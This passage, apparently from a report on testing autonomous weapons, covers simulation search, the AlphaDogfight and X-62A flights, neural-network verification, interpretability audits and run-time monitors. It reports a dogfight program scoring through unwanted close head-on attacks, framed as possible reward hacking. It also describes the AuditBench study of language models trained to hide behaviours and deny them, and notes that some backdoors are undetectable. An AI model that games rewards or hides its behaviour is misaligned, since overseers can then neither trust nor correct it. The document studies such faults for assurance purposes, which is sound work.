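as large as possible, where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t, given what has already happened.

Suppose a strong gust has an independent 1 in 10 chance of occurring each second, and the flight policy crashes if gusts occur in all three of the last seconds before impact. Random simulation would produce this crash about once in 1,000 flights. The search finds it sooner because it counts near misses with the ground as progress and tries more disturbances like the ones that caused them. If the policy also crashes after a camera failure that happens once in a million flights, the search will select the gusts over the camera failure because they are more likely.

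The search depends on how testers define failure. If they count any attack on a vehicle labelled "armoured" as a success, the search will miss an attack on an armoured ambulance. It also finds individual failures but does not estimate how often they occur. Like the attacks on Go programs, it can get stuck.

### Red teams

A red team is a group of people who try to defeat the system as an enemy would. The Department of Defense's autonomous systems guidebook recommends this kind of adversarial testing. Unlike a search program, a red team isn't limited to the disturbances in the simulator. No simulator of walking people would have included the Marines' cardboard box unless somebody had already thought of it. But people are slow and tire of repetition, so the two methods work well together. The red team finds a new kind of trick, and the program then searches its variations for the most damaging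 ones. This works only if the makers can add the trick to the simulator.

### How testers check a simulator

The value of simulation results depends on how closely the simulator matches the real world. Engineers first compare parts of the simulator, such as its models of motor thrust or wing lift, with measurements. They then fly the real munition, feed the recorded wind and commands into the simulator, and compare the simulated flight path with the real one. The most demanding check is to predict new flights, because engineers can adjust a simulator until it matches old ones.

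Counting failures is a poor way to check a simulator against live flights. Suppose a million simulated flights produce 100 failures, or 1 in 10,000. Thirty live flights without a failure are consistent with that rate, but also with a rate of 9 per cent. Measurements are more informative. If the simulator predicts that the munition will land 1 metre from its aiming point on average, and 30 live flights average 1.8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.09 metres (0.5/√30). The gap is almost nine times that, so the simulator is clearly wrong about accuracy. If the two had agreed, the result would have supported the simulator only for the kinds of flight that the testers made.

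Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more dangerous, because training reinforces whatever earns a high reward in the simulator. For example, a simulator might exaggerate lift in very tight turns. A conventional autopilot rarely makes such turns, so its live flights will agree well with the simulator. But a learned policy may learn that tight turns save time and use them constantly. It then spends much of its flight in turns that the simulator models incorrectly, where a real munition may stall. Testers therefore need to validate the simulator with flights by the trained policy itself, and to do so again if retraining changes how it flies.

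Another approach is to train in many slightly different simulators, randomly varying lift, wind and delays so that the policy cannot rely on one simulator's errors. In 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin tried this in a project called Have Remy. According to Aerospace America, they trained programs to evade missiles in simplified, randomised simulations and then flew them on a modified F-16. Lockheed reported good transfer from simulation across more than 100 test points, but The Aviationist (2026) said it was unclear whether the team had retrained the programs between flights. If it had, the result partly reflects how fast engineers can correct a program, rather than how well the original simulation training worked. Defense One (2026) also reported that the missile warning was simulated.

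Simulation is more reliable for finding faults than for ruling them out. When a simulated flight fails, testers can often reproduce the conditions in a few live flights and see whether the fault is real, but they cannot confirm a million simulated successes this way.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

Air combat provides the best public example of a learned component going from simulation to live flight. In 2019, DARPA invited eight teams to build programs that could fly an F-16 in a simulated one-on-one gun duel. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest, and its staff described it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). In the final in August 2020, a program by a small company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's 16 kills to 4. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", five rounds to none.

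Heron's program won largely through head-on gun attacks. It turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. American pilots normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart in training and may not attack head-on. Keeping a distance also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the program had not been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

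It is debatable whether this was reward hacking. The contest rewarded kills, and the program got them, which is what the designers wanted if their aim was to win. But if they wanted a program that could fly a real F-16 beside people, it scored well through behaviour they did not want. DeMay and colleagues warn that the extra rewards developers add to guide learning often encourage unintended behaviour, but they do not blame such rewards for Heron's attacks.

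The trials exposed the behaviour, and thousands of people watched it. But it was scored as a success, and recognising the problem required knowing the training rules. Even a fault this conspicuous, which is easy to notice in a duel between two aircraft, would be much harder to notice among a million simulated flights if testers looked only at the win rate.

The 5–0 result is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the rounds were independent, five straight wins show with 95 per cent confidence only that the program would beat this pilot more than 55 per cent of the time. The program also had perfect information about its opponent's position and movement, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. A DARPA commentator credited it with "superhuman aiming ability", but told Breaking Defense that the trials were not definitive and had shown AI working in one specific scenario (*AI Slays Top F-16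 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, 2020). Banger had five attempts to find a weakness, whereas the programs that beat KataGo were trained over a huge number of games.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA next moved learned programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified to imitate other aircraft. Search, a test pilot, writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that each team worked through software and hardware-in-the-loop simulation before live flight. This required months of planning, dozens of organisations and millions of dollars in flight time.

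In December 2022, four organisations flew their AI programs against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real, piloted F-16. The two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights.

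The campaign comprised 21 flights in three periods, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. They reprogrammed the learned components almost daily and could switch between versions in the air. This is an efficient way to develop a program, but it provides little statistical evidence about any one version. Even if a single version had made all 21 flights without breaking a rule, that would rule out only violation rates above about 13 per cent per flight. Each flight included several engagements, which add some evidence, but they are not independent tests because they share the same aircraft, weather and opponent.

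Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the DARPA programme that flew an AI against a human pilot, told Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) that the purpose was to show that such programs could be tested safely in air combat. Officials withheld the win-loss record. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quoted a speaker in DARPA's video who said that the campaign had produced no violations of the training rules. The aircraft also had software limits to prevent collisions and other dangerous actions, so the lack of violations reflects the learned program and its safeguards together. In the same video, Colonel James Valpiani, the head of the Test Pilot School, said that no civil or military route existed for certifying learned programs in flight-critical systems.

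These programs had to follow much stricter rules than the AlphaDogfight program, and testers measured whether they did. This suggests that developers can correct a known fault, such as flying too close, by adding the missing rule to training and testing, but it is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has written a rule for.

### The 2026 flights

According to Search, the X-62A programs in 2022 and 2023 received the other aircraft's data directly instead of working it out from sensors. This is like testing the munition's flight policy by giving it the tank's exact location, which leaves the classifier untested. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", and attributed this to its faster reactions. Fast reactions matter more with exact data than they would if the program first had to identify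 what it was looking at.

Two projects began to remove this advantage in 2026. In one, HAVE HEAT, the X-62A made 27 intercepts on eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor to approach a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin called the intercepts successful in *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), but it helped run the test and has an interest in the result.

The other project uses ordinary F-16s with a conversion kit called VENOM, which lets a pilot hand control to an AI program with a switch. According to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), the converted aircraft began airworthiness flights in June, and an AI program first controlled one in July. The pilot took off, handed over control and took it back to land. The aircraft will next serve in DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which focuses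 on combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme, told Aerospace America that the AI programs would have the same sensors and gaps in information as human pilots. They are to begin with basic dogfighting and work up to four aircraft against four, with electronic warfare and simulated weapons added during the tests.

### Safe flight and weapon use

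The flights have tested control of the aircraft much more thoroughly than decisions to use weapons:

| Test | Source of information about the opponent or threat | Opponent or threat | Weapon use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Exact data from the simulator | Other programs, then a pilot in a simulator | Simulated gun |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Exact data | Simulated aircraft | Simulated |
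| X-62A, September 2023 | Exact data from the other aircraft | F-16 with a pilot aboard | Simulated |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Simulated warning | Simulated missile | None, evasion only |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | Live infrared sensor | Real aircraft | None reported, intercepts only |
| VENOM, July 2026 | Not applicable | None reported | None reported |

The X-62A flights are good evidence that a learned program can fly a fighter close to another aircraft without an accident, at least with pilots and software limits as protection. They also provide some evidence about shooting, because the requirements the team tested included "weapons engagement zones, and clear avenues of fire," according to a Pentagon update quoted by DefenseScoop. A program that meets these requirements fires only when its target is within the permitted zone and nothing else is in the way.

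But these requirements concern the positions of aircraft, and the program did not have to identify its opponent. The dogfights did not test whether it could tell an enemy fighter from an airliner or a friendly aircraft, or whether it would hold fire when the identification was uncertain. The munition's classifier gets this kind of decision wrong when it mistakes a tractor for a tank. Testing these decisions requires a live sensor, as in HAVE HEAT, but following a designated aircraft is a different task from deciding whether to attack it. DARPA (2026) quoted Valpiani as saying that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in the confusion of real combat.

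## Can a learned component be proved correct or inspected from inside?

A test checks a network only on the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification checks every input in a region at once, including inputs that nobody thought of. It starts from a property, which states that whenever an input x lies in a region X, the network's output f(x) lies in a permitted set Y:

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

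A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Unlike evidence from successful trials, a proof holds regardless of how often each kind of input occurs in war.

### How a proof works

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and applies a fixed function to the total. The most common function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Here is a tiny network with two such units, whose inputs a and b each lie between 0 and 1:

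y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each step. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second. Their sum is therefore at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it includes the impossible case where both terms equal 1.

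Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If a ≥ b, the second term is 0, so y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first term is 0, so y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property always holds.

If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.99, the first case would have produced the counterexample a = 1, b = 0. Random testing finds a violation of that property only once in 10,000 tries, so a tester would need about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

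The drawback is that the number of cases can double with each unit whose total could be either positive or negative, so a network with n such units may need 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check. Practical verifiers therefore calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose. A unit needs no split if the bounds show that its total is always positive or always negative in the region.

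### The ACAS Xu networks

In the landmark case, *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified avionics. Engineers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance between the two aircraft, two angles and each aircraft's speed. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

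Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because a fault could lie between the tested points, so they checked ten properties instead. The table shows seven of them, with total computing times.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
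| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | None given |
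| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the new advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues proved the other three properties. One proof took 50 hours and about 550,000 splits, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

The last counterexample in the table exposed a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The fault could be found and corrected because the lookup table supplied a right answer for every situation. The loitering munition's classifier has no such table to copy, only photographs that people have labelled.

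### What size of network is feasible now

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which drew eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven teams entered in July 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The ACAS Xu problems are now routine. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the ones on which Katz and colleagues had run out of time. Faster hardware accounts for some of the gain.

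The table gives results for the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN. "Refuted" means that it found a counterexample.

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Controller for a simulated quadcopter | 275 | Flight remains stable | 68 proved, 12 refuted, of 80 |
| Recogniser of indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a minute camera movement | 93 proved, 6 refuted, of 100 |
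| VGG16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to some or all pixels | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Same label after each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | None proved, 36 refuted, of 45 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGG16 but failed on many properties of transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound tightly. Proofs are also easier over small regions, because a small change to an image leaves most units firmly positive or firmly negative. In earlier work by Katz and colleagues on ACAS Xu, proving that one network's advice stayed the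 same around a particular input took 6 seconds for small changes but four hours for changes ten times as large.

Across the whole main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. Researchers submit problems that they consider worth attempting, and the entrants vote on which ones belong in the main track, so the tool might not settle the same share of the questions an army might ask.

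A verifier can also make mistakes. One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 vision-transformer properties. A false proof there could go unnoticed, because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed that set of problems, had left out most images with counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems, and even the overall winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that another program can check. An army that relied on a proof to approve a weapon would have good reason to demand checkable proofs too.

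The proof also has to be about the network the weapon runs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the version with rounded weights on the munition's processor.

### Small changes and new scenes

Most image properties in the competition have the same form. Researchers take a photograph x₀ and ask whether the label stays the same for every image x in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε:

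label(x) = label(x₀) whenever |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

This guarantee is useful against the adversarial images that testing with random noise almost never finds. If a verifier proves it, no attacker can change the label by altering the pixels within that limit, however much computing power they have.

But the limits are tiny compared with the differences between real scenes. In the test with indoor objects, the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by less than a thousandth of a degree. A munition flying at 40 metres per second moves that far in a quarter of a microsecond. Even so, six of the 100 properties failed. Those failures may overstate the problem, because the researchers gave each pixel its own range. A counterexample can therefore combine pixel values that no single camera position would produce, much as interval arithmetic allowed both terms of the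 small network to equal 1.

Developers can train a network so that such properties are easier to prove, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small pictures into ten categories. A network trained for changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 was right on 83.5 per cent of test pictures, and both right and provably stable on 66.0 per cent. With the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps, those figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A setting sun changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps. Proofs for these networks are also slow. Across six of them, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

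None of these proofs would catch the munition's tractor fault. A proof that starts from a photograph of a tractor at noon covers only slightly altered versions of that photograph, and a photograph of the same tractor at dusk differs too much to be covered. Thousands of such proofs for midday photographs would still not cover the tractor at dusk.

One way to cover larger changes is to attach a second network that generates images. The competition included a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers connected it to a generator that draws the view from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings. The verifier then had to consider only those four numbers instead of every pixel. The 60 properties required the steering command to stay close to a simple formula, and nine tools settled all of them.

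The munition's makers could try this with a generator that varies the height of the sun and the position of the loader. The proof would cover every image the generator can produce, including combinations that a test plan might omit. But it would not cover anything missing from the generator, and real images might differ from the generated ones. Simulators have the same weakness, although a verifier would at least check all of the simulated world instead of a sample.

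### Properties that nobody can write down

Verification works best where the inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can write "the intruder is within 500 metres and approaching from the left" as a few inequalities. The munition's flight policy also takes physical inputs, including positions, speeds and the wind. Its makers could specify that the munition must never dive while the target is more than 100 seconds away. The policy that crashes on purpose when its target is distant would violate this property, and a verifier would probably find a counterexample quickly. A property requiring a left turn whenever the target lies to the left would expose the policy that always flies to the centre of the search area.

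These properties concern single commands. Proving that a whole flight is safe also requires a mathematical model of how the aircraft responds. For the quadcopter in the competition, that model was a small network trained to imitate the aircraft's motion in two dimensions. The proofs apply to that model, and a real quadcopter in gusty air may behave differently.

Someone also has to think of the right property to prove. Even in ACAS Xu, where experts were working with only five inputs, one of the ten properties turned out to be badly chosen. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated this rule, but after further study they accepted the behaviour, because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice, which could reasonably be a turn even when the intruder was far away.

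The classifier is much harder to prove correct. To prove that it recognises every armoured vehicle, its makers would need a mathematical description of all images that show one. If they had that description, they could program it directly and would hardly need a learned classifier. Verification therefore usually starts from a labelled photograph and checks only that the classifier gives the same label after any small change to the image. But if the labelling team has marked a tractor as an armoured vehicle, the verifier may prove that the classifier will keep labelling it as one after any such change.

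The categories that matter most in law, such as "combatant" and "surrendering", are harder still because they have no formal specification. Whether someone is a combatant depends on facts such as membership of an armed force, which may not be visible from the air. Surrender depends on what a person means to communicate, and raised hands can look different under a blanket, from above or on a wounded man. A second network could supply a working definition, but then the proof would show only that the classifier's outputs match that network's, which may themselves be wrong.

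Verification can be useful without covering the whole system. A proof that the munition never leaves its search area would be valuable even if target recognition rested on other evidence. That is a good reason to verify the flight policy, but the army would still have no proof for target recognition, which determines who is killed.

### Looking for faults inside a network

Interpretability research studies a network's weights and internal signals to try to work out how it produces its answers. It is attractive because an inspector doesn't have to state a complete property in advance. If inspection showed that the munition's classifier relied on mud to identify tanks, the makers would know that it might fail in snow before anyone had photographed a tank in those conditions.

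Researchers test such methods by planting a fault and asking investigators to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country, and to avoid admitting it. The investigator, another language model, could chat with each target and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

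With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent, but it did not look inside the network at all. It used a third model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. The tools that examined or altered internal signals did less well:

- On targets that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had only the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent.
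- On targets that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference.
- Sparse autoencoders, which translate a network's internal signals into features that people may recognise, provided little benefit on any kind of target.
- One method pushed the target's internal signals towards honesty. It lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the automated investigator, which sometimes ignored the evidence or failed to separate it from noise. People may do better. In a 2025 audit that the paper cites, three of four human teams found a language model's hidden objective.

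The test that produced the 58 per cent figure was in one respect easier than inspecting a real weapon. The investigator could make ten guesses and knew that every target had a hidden behaviour. An inspector of a real weapon would not know whether there was anything to find, and would have to check many wrong guesses. An inspection that found nothing would therefore be weak evidence that the weapon was sound.

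Planted faults may also be a poor guide to natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the success of interpretability methods depends strongly on how researchers trained the fault into the model, and it too got little valid signal from sparse autoencoders. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps investigators find planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones. Sabotage could be even harder to detect, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to a tester who can read the weights.

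All these audits examined language models rather than military vision or control networks. The tools that worked best would not transfer directly to the munition's classifier, because they rely on getting the audited model to produce revealing text, and the classifier only returns a score. The closest military work is the radar research by Li and colleagues and by Shaya, who studied the background shortcut by blanking out parts of images, without interpreting the weights.

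An armed force could run the same kind of audit on its own classifiers. One team could train several, some on photographs in which every tank stands on mud, and a second team could try to identify the faulty ones without access to the training data. Including classifiers without the fault would also show how often the second team raises false alarms. The results would be more relevant to weapons than findings about hidden flattery in a language model, although planted faults might still be easier to find than accidental ones.

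### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA has tried to provide stronger guarantees through two programmes. The older, Assured Autonomy, covered learned components in physical systems such as vehicles and aircraft. DARPA (2020) explained that machine learning lacked the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correct behaviour. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* also faulted existing safety standards for assuming that a system stops learning once it is in use. The programme therefore aimed at "continual assurance", which combines evidence gathered during design with monitoring in operation. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, featured the programme on its website in May 2022 (*Assured Autonomy*, 2022).

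The results listed in the abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* are mainly tools and research: a toolbox for building safety arguments, a neural-network verification competition, workshops and publications. These are useful, and the progress on ACAS Xu shows how much a shared set of problems can help a field. But the abstract reports no measurement of how much safer any military system became, and it says that challenges remain for safety-critical uses.

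The newer programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), is more ambitious. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system can do and when it will fail. In December 2025 the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to lead the programme's testing (*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025).

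AIQ's manager, Patrick Shafto, wrote in the abstract of *Combining theory and benchmarks*, his keynote on AIQ's first year, that current evaluation offers "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He said he would describe promising directions but gave no figures in the abstract. Even if AIQ fully succeeded, it might not help with the munition, because DARPA asked researchers for guarantees about generative AI, which produces output such as text and images. Such guarantees would matter more for language-model agents in a headquarters than for a classifier that decides whether a vehicle is a tank.

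## Can limits enforced in operation catch what testing missed?

When engineers cannot prove in advance that a learned component will respect a limit, they can use run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism checks each command in flight and overrides any that would break the limit. This mechanism is much simpler than the learned component, so engineers can verify it by ordinary means. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" and recommends it partly because it lets testers try riskier manoeuvres without losing the aircraft.

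### How the override works

Many designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a backup controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that decides which of them is in control. Many times a second, the system repeats these steps:

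1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be if it followed that command for one short interval.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the command goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes this version of the switching rule. For the loitering munition, let x be its current position and motion, u the command from the learned flight policy, and F(x, u) the predicted position and motion one interval later. Let R be the recovery region, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the munition within its limits. The policy's command goes ahead only if

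F(x, u) ∈ R

Suppose the limit is the edge of the search area and the backup is a hard turn. At 40 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the munition turns with a radius of about 163 metres. If it is flying straight at the edge in still air, it moves that much closer while turning parallel to the edge, and it covers another 4 metres between checks a tenth of a second apart. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at least 167 metres from the edge, or about 237 metres with a wind of 10 metres per second towards the edge.

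The monitor applies the same check to a policy that learned the wrong goal as to a sound one, whatever the reason for the command, so the method suits components that nobody can verify. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run correctly in every cycle, and a crash in the operating system could stop both. Some designers therefore put them on a separate chip. The backup can also be an older design with a long record. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the simpler control laws of the 747.

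*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that a backup controller is safe. A system of this kind can return at any time to the last safe path it calculated (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

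Civil aviation has a standard, ASTM F3269, that sets out how a monitor and a backup can keep an aircraft safe when one of its functions is too complex to certify by the usual methods. ASTM International issued it in 2017 for drones and broadened it in 2021 to other aircraft. The standard concerns safe flight, so a weapon could meet it and still attack the wrong vehicle.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

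American fighters already carry a system that works this way, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Here the untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be unconscious or concentrating on a target. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path would barely clear the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force article *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes how the system saved a trainee who had passed out from the force of a manoeuvre.

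The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the higher count may be more recent. Flying an intact aircraft into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. But the laboratory helped develop the system, and a count of saves does not show how often the system activated too late or without need.

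The record is still good evidence that a simple monitor can prevent deaths that training and testing did not. But this is a favourable case, because the terrain is mapped and rarely changes, and pulling up is nearly always safe. The learned programs on the X-62A also flew with similar software limits.

### Limits for the munition

Several of the munition's limits are just as easy to define. The table gives possible versions.

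| Limit | What the monitor uses | Backup action | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the search area | Satellite navigation and motion sensors | Turn away from the edge | An enemy can jam or imitate navigation signals |
| Stop searching after 30 minutes | Clock | Disarm the warhead and come down in a chosen field | The falling munition can still hurt someone |
| Stay above 100 metres until an attack begins | Altimeter and terrain map | Climb | The map may omit a new mast or building |
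| Launch no more than 20 munitions per operation | Counter in the launcher | Block further launches | All 20 may have the same built-in fault |

The altitude limit would stop the policy that dives into the ground to save time when its target is far away. None of the four limits would stop the policy that always flies to the centre of the search area, since it can hit a farmhouse there without breaking any of them. The makers could add a monitor that compares the munition's predicted point of impact with the position of the detected vehicle, and breaks off the dive if the two are more than 10 metres apart. This check would not require identifying the vehicle.

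Someone still has to choose the right limits. The Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary that depends on many quantities at once and to check it in real time. If the limits are too strict, the monitor will also interrupt attacks that should proceed, which gives commanders a reason to loosen them.

### Why the monitor cannot check the target

Instruments can measure position, height and time, but no instrument measures whether an object is a lawful target. To check the classifier's decision about a tractor, a monitor would have to tell tractors from tanks. If it did this more reliably than the classifier, the makers would use it as the classifier, and would then have no more reliable monitor to check it.

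A second classifier could serve as a partial check, though it may share the first one's faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception, notes that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the faults they share. For example, a laser could measure the length of each vehicle, and the monitor could forbid attacks on anything shorter than 6 metres. This would protect a 5-metre tractor even if the classifier labelled it a tank with full confidence, but it would not protect a lorry, a combine harvester or an armoured ambulance. Simple checks can rule out some wrong targets, but they cannot establish that the remaining targets are lawful.

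### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor blocks the attack when it detects an input unlike the training data. The simplest version uses the classifier's own confidence, which was badly misleading in the Air Force experiment that General Simpson described. Liang, Li and Srikant tested a better version in an experiment published in 2018. They trained a network on small photographs in ten categories, then compared two detectors, each set to accept 95 per cent of photographs of the familiar kind. When given photographs from a different collection, the detector based on plain confidence wrongly accepted 34.7 per cent of them, while the improved detector accepted 4.3 per cent.

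If these figures held in war, the detectors would make a real difference to the munition. If one engagement in five takes place in untested conditions, those conditions could cause up to 20 per cent of attacks to go wrong without a detector. The plain detector would lower this to about 8 per cent of the attacks that go ahead, and the improved one to about 1 per cent. Both would also block 5 per cent of attacks in familiar conditions.

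Such results probably overstate how well the detectors work, because photographs from another collection are easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a common tractor in unusual light. Detectors also measure unfamiliarity rather than error. If the labelling team had wrongly marked some tractors as armoured vehicles, a detector would not flag similar tractors, because they would be familiar from the training data.

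### Human supervision and the Patriot shootdowns

In principle, a person can make the judgement that a monitor cannot, so armed forces often propose an operator who watches the weapon and can stop an attack. The best-documented failure of this safeguard involves the Patriot, an American air-defence system that entered service in the 1980s. Its computer classified objects on radar by rules that people had written, so it was not a learned system.

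In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot, had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode.

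Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system's rules for this class were very broad because they covered many kinds of missile from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

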